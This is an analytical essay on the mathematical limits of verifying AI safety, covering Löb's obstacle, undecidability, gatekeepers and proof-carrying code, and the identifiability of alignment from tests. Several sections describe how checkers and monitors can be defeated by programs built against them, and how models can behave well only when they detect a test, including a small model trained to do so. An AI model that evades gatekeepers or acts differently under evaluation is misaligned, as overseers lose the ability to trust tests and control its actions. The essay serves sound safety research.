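Stronger axioms would settle this example, but every trustworthy proof system has similar gaps. Suppose a system could prove a program harmless whenever it is, and never when it isn't. One computer could run the program and stop if it did harm, while a second went through all the system's proofs and stopped if it found one that the program is harmless. One of the two would always stop, and together they would decide the harming problem. Since no algorithm can decide that problem, the system must fail to prove some harmless programs harmless.

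A careful verifier can turn down whatever it cannot certify, so incompleteness doesn't force it to approve anything dangerous.

### Trusting a successor

Gödel's second theorem causes a subtler problem for an AI that designs its own replacement. In Haider's example, Deep Thought 1.0 takes an action only if it can prove that the consequences are good, and it has to design Deep Thought 2.0. Suppose the successor follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. Ideally, before switching the successor on, Deep Thought 1.0 would prove that any action the successor proves good really is good.

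Löb's theorem (1955) prevents this, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes it as a limit on self-trust. If a proof system can prove "if *s* is provable in this system, then *s* is true", it can already prove *s*. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that cutting the brakes of a bus has good consequences.

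Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a proof system *F* proves "if *F* proves *s*, then *s*". Adding the axiom "*s* is false" gives a larger system, *F*\*, which proves that *F* does not prove *s*. This is equivalent to proving that *F*\* is consistent, since adding "*s* is false" to *F* produces a contradiction exactly when *F* proves *s*. So *F*\* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. *F*\* is therefore inconsistent, which means that *F* proves *s*.

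In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle". They studied agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, generation after generation, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Haider's much broader conclusion, that no containment mechanism can be foolproof because no system can completely verify its own safety, doesn't follow. The theorem rules out justifying blanket trust in a successor's reasoning from within the same proof system, but it doesn't prevent Deep Thought 1.0, or its human designers, from proving something specific about Deep Thought 2.0, such as that it halts when an operator presses a button.

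Researchers have also tried to get around the obstacle, for example by giving the successor fewer axioms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) can prove the consistency of any given finite set of its own axioms. For statements such as "this program never does harm", consistency is enough, provided the set includes basic arithmetic. If the successor proved such a statement and it were false, some finite run of the program would do harm. The successor's axioms could also prove that this run does harm, so they would be inconsistent. A parent that reasons in ZFC can therefore trust such a successor's proofs of harmlessness. But the successor faces the same problem with its own successor, so each generation must reason from weaker axioms than the last.

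Designers could instead limit what the successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. According to the paper, if the successor may act, "the problem becomes much harder". A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about tiling agents, similarly prefers designs in which some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very capable.

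Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Reasoning that falls short of proof may also avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls it plausible that a system that makes heuristic estimates could trust itself, but says that nobody yet understands such a system well enough to check.

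The self-improving systems built so far avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because they don't prove anything about their successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. They also found a mismatch between a version's score and its potential for further improvement. Nobody has a proof that the successors such a system builds are safe.

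### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn a similar self-reference into a claim about what people can do and an AI can't. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. All three terms have special meanings:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may always say "don't know".
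- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every single problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. One failure is enough to disqualify it.

The simplest version of the proof starts with an AI system *A* that judges whether programs halt and always finishes. It then constructs a program that asks *A* whether that same program halts. If *A* answers "it halts", the program loops forever. If *A* gives any other answer, the program halts. An accurate *A* can therefore never answer "it halts", so the program does halt. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can follow this reasoning and know that the program halts, but *A* can never correctly give that answer. By the strict definition, *A* doesn't reason at human level.

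Retraining doesn't remove the problem. An improved system could solve the program built around *A*, but someone could build a new program around the improved system. Letting *A* give probabilities doesn't help either. Even if its probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth, *A* has to abstain on some program that provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result from halting to entering "harmful" states, provided that *A* always finishes and doesn't enter such states itself.

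The human advantage is smaller than it looks. People can "prove" that the program halts only by assuming that *A* is accurate, so if *A* isn't, their solution may be wrong too. *A* can't safely make the same assumption, because it would then answer "it halts" and make itself wrong. Assuming its own accuracy would be close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. The same trick works against humans, since a program that waits for Alice's answer and then does the opposite would make her wrong, while an AI that trusted her could predict what the program does. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they don't mean to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

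They also acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Such a system might outperform people at everything except contrary programs built around its own answers, and it would still not count as reasoning at human level under the definition. Summarising the theorem as "safe AGI is impossible" changes the meaning of two of the three terms. A system that answered every question correctly could still be dangerous if someone asked it how to make a weapon.

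### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a program is safe may no longer hold after the program changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm could predict if an update will keep a system safe. In the paper's model, an update rule turns each program into its next version, whose behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Programs that never answer count as unsafe, and the rule must keep them unsafe. It must also make at least one safe program unsafe.

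For any such rule, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses the fact that preserving this status is itself a non-trivial semantic property, and all such properties are undecidable by Rice's theorem.

The paper then concludes that no algorithm can predict the effect of the update even on a program already known to be safe. This doesn't follow, and one of the paper's own examples refutes it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the updated program answers no input except possibly 0. No updated program is safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be. The theorem still applies to the example, but only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with.

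A weaker claim does hold: for some update rules, knowing that a system is safe today is not enough to predict whether it will be safe tomorrow. Suppose a program's answer to input 0 is a number that encodes some computation, and the update makes the next version finish that computation before it answers anything. The present version answers every input, but the next version does so only if the computation halts, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

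Other rules cause no trouble. If each update adds one to all of a program's numerical answers, its behaviour keeps changing forever, but it never stops answering. A system that keeps changing can therefore have lasting certification, contrary to the paper's "Safety-Generality Dichotomy". Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small fixed set of updates, but says this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

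#### Chains of supervisors

A second AGI could also supervise the first, a third could supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee, because nothing certifies that the top supervisor will keep working correctly as it changes, and any supervisor added above it has the same problem. The argument is directed at proposals for "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people check other AI systems.

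The result assumes that every supervisor can run any program and also rewrites itself in ways that may break it. The paper defends the first assumption by arguing that a weaker supervisor would miss some of what the supervised system does. It gives no comparable defence of the second, and designers could prevent the supervisor from changing its own code. Even the first assumption fails if the supervised system has to prove that its actions are safe. Checking a formal proof is mechanical, so a simple program can check a proof that only a far more capable system could have found. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That would make the system less useful, perhaps seriously so, but the chain of supervisors would still end.

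### Building only what people can prove safe

Alfonseca and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita both assume that a truly general system must be able to run any program. In one sense this is easy to accept, since a person with enough paper can work through any program, but that ability is not dangerous by itself. HaltHarm does harm because it acts in the world after its computation ends, with no check in between. A system could run arbitrary programs internally and still be limited to a few permitted actions, each subject to a check.

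The premise is much less plausible if it means that a useful system must run whatever it receives, for as long as it takes, and act on the result. The users of an epidemic model choose how many days it simulates. A search for a drug or a proof may have no natural end, but its users can stop it at a deadline and lose only what it would have found later. Gumbau Mezquita avoids the issue by defining any system that has stopped changing its behaviour as "narrow", which would include a frozen system that could do every human job. The coding agents that Wang and colleagues describe show that some developers want systems that write and run new code, so running arbitrary programs is a likely design choice, though not a requirement of intelligence.

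Undecidability doesn't prevent designers from building only systems that they can prove safe. They can look for a proof and build the system only if they find one. They will reject some harmless systems this way, and the most useful ones might be among them.

In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, people could run only provably harmless programs and lose little except some speed. A monitor can run any program *R* one step at a time and stop it if the next step is a call to HarmHumans(). The combination is provably harmless whatever *R* is. If *R* was already harmless, the monitor never intervenes, and the output is the same but takes a little longer. The theorem shows that nobody can always predict whether a program will reach the harmful step, but a monitor doesn't need to predict this if it can recognise the step when it comes.

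Harmful actions are rarely labelled as such. Whether an email, a trade or a DNA sequence does damage depends on what other people and machines do next, so a monitor would have to predict consequences in a world that nobody can model completely. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that even stating safety objectives formally can be hard for complex tasks. Engineers were able to verify an operating system because they could write down what it was supposed to do, but nobody has yet defined "does not harm people" in a form that a proof about a general-purpose AI could use. For now, a rule requiring such a proof would probably exclude the most capable systems, including any that are safe.

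## Finite machines and restricted programs

The undecidability theorems apply to machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so some algorithm can in principle answer any yes-or-no question about what a program will do on one. Designers can also restrict which programs they run. Both points weaken the argument from undecidability, but relying on either has drawbacks.

### What finite memory rescues

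A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states. Suppose it runs a program that makes no random choices and receives no further input. If the program is still running after 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, the computer must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it can only repeat itself. An observer who has seen no harm by then knows that the program is harmless.

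Nobody can watch that long, because even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine that takes outside input is even harder to analyze, because someone would also have to check every possible input.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, which would in turn need an even larger one to check it. But the difficulty is time rather than memory, since about 2*m* bits are enough to run a program that uses *m* bits of memory and count its steps.

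### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building only systems for which the question is decidable, starting with a guarantee that the system halts. They assume a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input has *L* bits, one can run the network on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and run the judge on each result.

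This makes alignment decidable but, as Melo and colleagues concede, intractable. With 100 characters at eight bits each, there are 2<sup>800</sup> possible inputs. They mention 2<sup>80</sup> as a tractable scale, but checking even that many at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

Their more practical idea is a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. The system therefore never releases an output that the judge rejects, and nobody has to predict what the network will produce. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge.

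Loops can destroy the guarantee. A language model's operators cut off its output after a fixed number of pieces of text, but an AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a utility function, *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), in which the cost of time *C*(*t*) eventually exceeds any possible reward *R*(*s*). The counter is safer because it stops the system whatever its goal. The time cost works only if the system maximises that function, which is a linking premise.

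Melo and colleagues also write that once halting is decidable, so are a system's other properties, including its alignment. That holds only if designers also limit the inputs. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives a counterexample in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. For any computation *T*, one can write a program that receives a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *T* has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for every *n* exactly when *T* runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every *T* whether it does.

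Halting also does not make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A system that always stops within an hour can still cause harm in the first minute.

### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure can be, for example, a grid that records a machine's run, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any machine, one can write a sentence that is true of a grid exactly when the grid records a complete run of that machine, ending in a halt. Some finite grid therefore fits the sentence if and only if the machine halts. A procedure that could confirm every case in which no finite grid fits would also confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, which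 no procedure can do.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. However, the same paper states that the question is decidable by exhaustive search for any one given finite structure, and Melo and colleagues need only that.

The paper argues that an AI that modifies itself might turn into any finite configuration next, so the universal guarantee is needed. This isn't convincing for a machine of fixed size. A computer with *m* bits still has *m* bits after it rewrites its own code, so every later version is one of the same 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the hardware can grow without limit, and even then the owners could in principle check again after each expansion.

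Intractability is a better objection. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows modestly (polynomially) with the size of the problem. The paper uses chess to illustrate how little finiteness can help. Each of the game's roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions has a correct verdict, but no computer could work through them all.

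The paper goes too far when it infers that some cases have no method faster than exponential. Its assumption that P differs from PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods, and some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. The paper also asserts, without proof, that a general specification of alignment needs a logical language expressive enough for this hardness to apply. A designer who can state a simpler requirement may have a much easier problem.

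### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle goes back to arbitrary programs and asks exactly which verdicts are out of reach. In the model, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can take as long as it likes. It works from rulebooks, finite sets of rules under which every verdict comes with evidence that a simple procedure can check. Ideally, one rulebook would cover every compliant program, another would cover every violating one, and neither would ever be wrong. Pérez-Acle proves that no such pair exists for any of three ordinary rules:

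| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first *T* steps only | Yes | Yes |

The proofs embed an arbitrary computation in a program. For a prohibition, that program is again HaltHarm. An observer can confirm a violation by waiting for it, but confirming compliance would require showing that the computation never halts.

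The confidentiality rule compares everything a program publishes when a one-bit secret is 0 with everything it publishes when the secret is 1. A program that runs a given computation and then publishes the secret complies only if the computation never halts, so compliance can't be confirmed in general. Another program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but runs the computation before publishing "0" if the secret is 1. The two outputs are the same if the computation halts, but if it never halts, the program publishes nothing when the secret is 1 and therefore leaks. Leaks can't be confirmed in general either, because an observer who has seen no output can't tell whether some will appear later.

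The requirement to answer every input has the same two-sided problem. Suppose a program receives the number *n*, runs the computation for *n* steps and answers only if the computation hasn't halted by then. This program meets the requirement only if the computation never halts. Another program, which waits for the computation to halt before answering any input, violates the requirement only if the computation never halts.

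A general theorem about rules that concern visible behaviour underlies all three results. A verdict is confirmable only if a finite record of what the program has done can settle it, regardless of what the program does later, and if one can list the records that count. One can confirm that a program has performed the forbidden operation, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require, where possible, something that a program visibly does, such as calling an audit routine on a given input. Compliance with such a rule is confirmable, but confirming it shows only that the program called the routine.

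For any rulebook that never wrongly permits a program, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program that it fails to permit. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. Because the rulebook never wrongly permits a program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is about as long as the rulebook plus a fixed amount of code, which came to more than 900 characters in a demonstration with four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters. This particular program isn't useful, but every such rulebook leaves out infinitely many harmless programs.

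### A time limit

If the gatekeeper stops every program after *T* steps, it only has to check those steps, which it can do by running the program in isolation. All three rules then become decidable, although the duty to answer also requires someone to fix how many inputs to check. However, the limit changes the rules. "Never within *T* steps" is weaker than "never", so the operators have to stop the program at the limit.

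Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right can't, for every program, reach a verdict much faster by reading the code than by running it. As in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, one can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore take about *T* steps, up to a constant factor, so that the program runs out of time. In the worst case, it is hardly better than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

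Letting a checker flip coins doesn't make the problem decidable. If a coin-flipping checker gave the right answer with probability at least two-thirds on every program, a checker without coins could tally its answers over all possible coin flips and return the more probable one.

Pérez-Acle applies the time bound to finite machines by setting *T* to 2<sup>*m*</sup>, the point by which an *m*-bit machine must have repeated a state. But the program that forces the checker to take that long has to run the checker itself, which may require more than *m* bits. A gatekeeper could therefore exclude such programs by accepting only those too small to run the checker, though it would still face the hardness that Gumbau Mezquita describes.

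### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

The troublesome programs so far are rather contrived, but Pérez-Acle also gives a short, readable one. It searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so every feasible test will pass the program. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, tests of 10 to 1,000,000 steps all did. The tests did catch a similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

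The conjecture is still open, although AI has come closer to proving it. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker claim that every even number above two is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3) meet that condition as well as primes, so the result doesn't show that the program is safe.

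Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture. Strictly, this is a limit on what people can know. If the conjecture is true, a rulebook that simply lists the program as permitted is correct, but nobody has grounds to trust it.

Doubt about such a program can sometimes be resolved. The 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and until recently no one knew whether it would halt. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The machine therefore runs forever, and a program that waits for it to halt before doing harm is harmless.

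### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe ones at the shortest length but missed 30.2 per cent at the longest. The highest miss rate at any length fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

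At every length, half of the unsafe programs had broken the rule by step 6, so random programs that break it tend to do so early. These numbers are probably somewhat too favorable, because Pérez-Acle left out programs that the analysis couldn't classify as safe or unsafe, and the hardest cases would be among them.

The result is the opposite when someone writes the program to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built from their own code, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. At every limit, the checker that ran the program for the full time was right and the other seven were wrong. Those seven included checkers that ran the program for half the time, searched its text for the forbidden operation, or forbade everything.

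It is even easier to design an unsafe program that passes a test of fixed length. In one of Pérez-Acle's designs, a program counts down from a number *d* and performs the forbidden operation at step 2*d* + 3. If *d* is 63, the operation happens at step 129, so the 128-step test that caught every unsafe random program misses it.

The obstacle is therefore adversarial, since chance rarely produces a program that defeats a reasonable test, but anyone who knows the test can write one. How much this matters for AI depends on who or what writes the programs. Pérez-Acle notes that the simulations don't estimate how deployed AI agents behave, and random strings of instructions are a poor model of their code. A coding assistant with no reason to deceive the gatekeeper might rarely cause trouble. If an AI system were trying to get harmful code past a gatekeeper whose methods it knew, the 1.6 per cent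 and the 128 steps would be no reason to expect the gatekeeper to stop it.

### Lists, budgets and proofs

A gatekeeper seldom has to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle proves that it can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit safe programs that the gatekeeper isn't required to admit. For example, if the only programs it must admit are those that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text and reject everything else. No such list exists if the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program.

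A conservative list rejects some safe programs. The simplest list for a prohibition admits only programs that never contain the forbidden operation. When Pérez-Acle tried this on every possible model of a tiny finite machine, it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3 per cent with five. For a similarly crude confidentiality list, which admits only machines that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Subtler methods reject fewer safe programs. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, methods that never err certified 98.2 per cent for safety. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status was known.

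Engineers already accept this trade. Linux lets people add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system called eBPF. A verifier first checks each program and admits only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. The Ethereum blockchain instead gives each transaction a limited supply of "gas". Every step of computation uses some, so no transaction can run forever. Another option is a runtime monitor, which blocks a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, without checking the program in advance.

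Proof-carrying code moves the work to the supplier, who must submit a formal proof with each program. The gatekeeper only checks the proof and doesn't have to trust the supplier, so an untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof. Gumbau Mezquita notes that if the system also modifies itself, it must stop after each change and wait for the new check. Otherwise, it acts without a certificate until the check is finished.

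Some other methods offer no such guarantee. Developers can have a trusted AI model review code from an untrusted one, or train a classifier to recognise unsafe code. Either may work well in practice, but the evidence has to come from experiments. Pérez-Acle's theorems imply that a fast classifier must err or abstain on some programs.

### Deciding what to prove

Proof-carrying code would be far more practical if proofs took little effort to produce, and AI is reducing that effort in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them. People can rely on it because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If AI systems can do the same for large programs, suppliers could attach proofs to software that nobody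 would have time to verify by hand.

A checked proof establishes the statement someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this by writing a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The usual statement requires two primes to add up exactly to the even number. Karazoupis replaced this equality with a remainder that can't go below zero, so 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six automatic checks. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic and found that the pair was a true solution only for 6.

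The checks worked correctly, since the faulty statement is provable. The error lay in the translation from the conjecture to the code, and a reader who knows the conjecture can find it by comparing the two. Such errors are often harder to find in software, because there may be no agreed statement to compare with. If the specification, the precise description of what the software should do, leaves out something people care about, the proof doesn't cover it.

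Even Pérez-Acle's short confidentiality rule is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges, because it compares what a program publishes but not when. Among the random programs, a 4,096-step test rejected 5,434 that obey the rule. Each publishes the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but at a speed that depends on the secret. A correct proof could certify all 5,434 as confidential, even though anyone who knew the code and could time the output could work out the secret.

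## The limits of testing

Developers can seldom prove how a large AI system will behave, so they test it. However, systems with different aims can behave identically in every test, in which case no one could determine from the results which aim a system has, even with unlimited computing power.

### Identifiability

In statistics, an unknown quantity is identifiable if different values would produce different probability distributions over what people can observe. Suppose a drug cures either 50 or 60 per cent of patients. Ten patients are too few to determine which rate is correct, but a few thousand would almost certainly be enough, so the cure rate is identifiable. If every patient also takes a second drug, researchers can't tell which of the two works, however many patients join the trial.

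Aims can be just as hard to tell apart. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin. Until the coin was moved, a system trying to get the coin would have made the same moves as one trying to reach the coin's usual place. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. While the coin stayed in one place, this ratio was 1, so someone who began 90 per cent confident that the system was after the coin should still have been 90 per cent confident after a million successful games.

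### A theorem about evaluations

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to AI. The "alignment verifiability problem" is whether a finite set of tests can identify a system's alignment. In the paper, an alignment hypothesis specifies how a system behaves in every possible interaction, perhaps because of its goals or rules, but an evaluator sees only some of those interactions. "Normative indistinguishability" means that everything the evaluator could observe has the same probability under different hypotheses.

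The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Finite testing: the evaluator observes behaviour in only a limited set of interactions.
- Conditional behaviour: the possible policies include some that depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the format of a prompt. The system doesn't have to recognise a test as a test.
- Hidden divergence: two hypotheses produce the same behaviour throughout the evaluation but different behaviour somewhere outside it.

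Under these assumptions, the evaluation can't determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the signals the system might receive. Every factor has the same value under both hypotheses, so each conversation has the same probability under both. Any score based on the conversations therefore has the same distribution under both, and no rule for choosing between them can do better than a guess.

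The proof relies almost entirely on the assumption of hidden divergence, and would succeed even if no policy depended on a signal. Santos-Grueiro defends the assumption by arguing that any finite set of observations leaves many hypotheses open for a system as complex as a language model. This is plausible, but a bad hypothesis that remains open can still be unlikely, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that a system which passes its tests is misaligned. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and denies that good behaviour implies deception. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a related proof by Agarwal that finite observations can't generally certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs, and notes that this too is a worst-case result.

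Tests can still catch violations, though the cause may remain unclear. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, while a misaligned one may cause none.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. The limit depends on the mutual information *I*, which measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If tests and real uses are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*). If the observations reveal nothing, *I* is zero and the system must behave the same way in both. But the limit is useful only when *I* is tiny. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points requires an *I* of at most 0.0000005, whereas observations that fully reveal whether the system is in a test give an *I* of about 0.69. Developers would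 also need to know every cue the system could detect.

### Two demonstrations

Santos-Grueiro illustrated the theorem with simulated agents that had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surrounded the bridge. In the layouts that represented real use, they were present only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava, while another took a risky shortcut if it detected too few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 runs in each setting:

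| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The rules that Santos-Grueiro gave the agents guaranteed that the tests could not tell them apart. The second agent seems to have failed almost every time the guardrails were missing, so a single test without them would probably have exposed it, but the evaluator would have had to think of removing them.

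The other demonstration used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to print "REFUSE" after a preface that announced a test and "COMPLY" after a preface that announced real use. On new requests it always printed the right label, but with reworded prefaces it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9 per cent). Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as uncertainty about which policy is active, but most of it came from the model failing to print a valid label, which happened in 1,920 cases. In 959 of the other 960, the model printed "REFUSE".

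This demonstration supports the assumption of conditional behaviour by showing that a language model can learn a policy that depends on such a signal. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple policies and would rarely produce one with a special branch for tests. About 1,500 training examples were enough to create the branch. This answer is weak because the examples explicitly taught the branch, so they don't show how often one would arise without being taught.

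### Behaviour and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that even seeing what an agent does in every possible test would not reveal what it wants. They study how an AI could learn people's preferences by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. In their model, a person has a reward function and a planner that turns it into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and tries to infer the reward function from it.

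For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, namely one that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out a single reward function. At least three odd explanations fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
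- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always fails.

An AI that tried to serve this person could go badly wrong, because whatever it did, some reward function that fit the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates its planner and reward function. They show that in any reasonable programming language, the three odd explanations are close to the shortest possible, because each takes only a little code once the policy is available. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward function changes the length very little, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as one in which they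 want the opposite and are very bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the odd ones, but this is a conjecture. They point out that the sensible account would have to describe people's biases in detail, such as how irrelevant digits from their social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. However, the odd accounts have to reproduce the same biased behaviour, so the sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The argument about reversal is stronger, but it shows only that the difference in length is small. Even a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter account by about 1,000 to 1 under a standard simplicity rule, and the argument does not establish which account is shorter.

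### Modest assumptions about people

People judge each other's wishes every day, and often agree. For example, if a student allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks and still misses the deadline, most people would infer that the student underestimated the work, not that the student wanted to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer what people want.

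Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions: that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and that they plan fairly well. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, who moved around small grids in search of rewards. A program watched them and inferred what they wanted. An ideal planner that relied on these inferences collected about 86 per cent of the available reward on average. The figure fell below 3 per cent when the program didn't start by assuming that people plan fairly well. Assuming only that people plan consistently isn't enough, because that also fits someone who reliably gets the opposite of what they want.

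A program can do without the assumption that people plan fairly well if it is told what they want in some tasks. When Shah and colleagues gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, the result was about 90 per cent. But the people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues say it is a strong assumption that people plan consistently, since real people may have different biases in different tasks.

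How much an observer can learn about someone's preferences also depends on what the observer assumes about their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually falls to zero, the observer can learn which option the person likes best but not how much they value the others. The observer can learn more by assuming that the person, after enough experience, chooses each option with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*βR*</sup>, where *R* is the option's value to them and *β* measures how consistently they choose the better option. If *β* is 1 and the person drinks tea 73 per cent of the time and coffee 27 per cent, they value tea ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than coffee.

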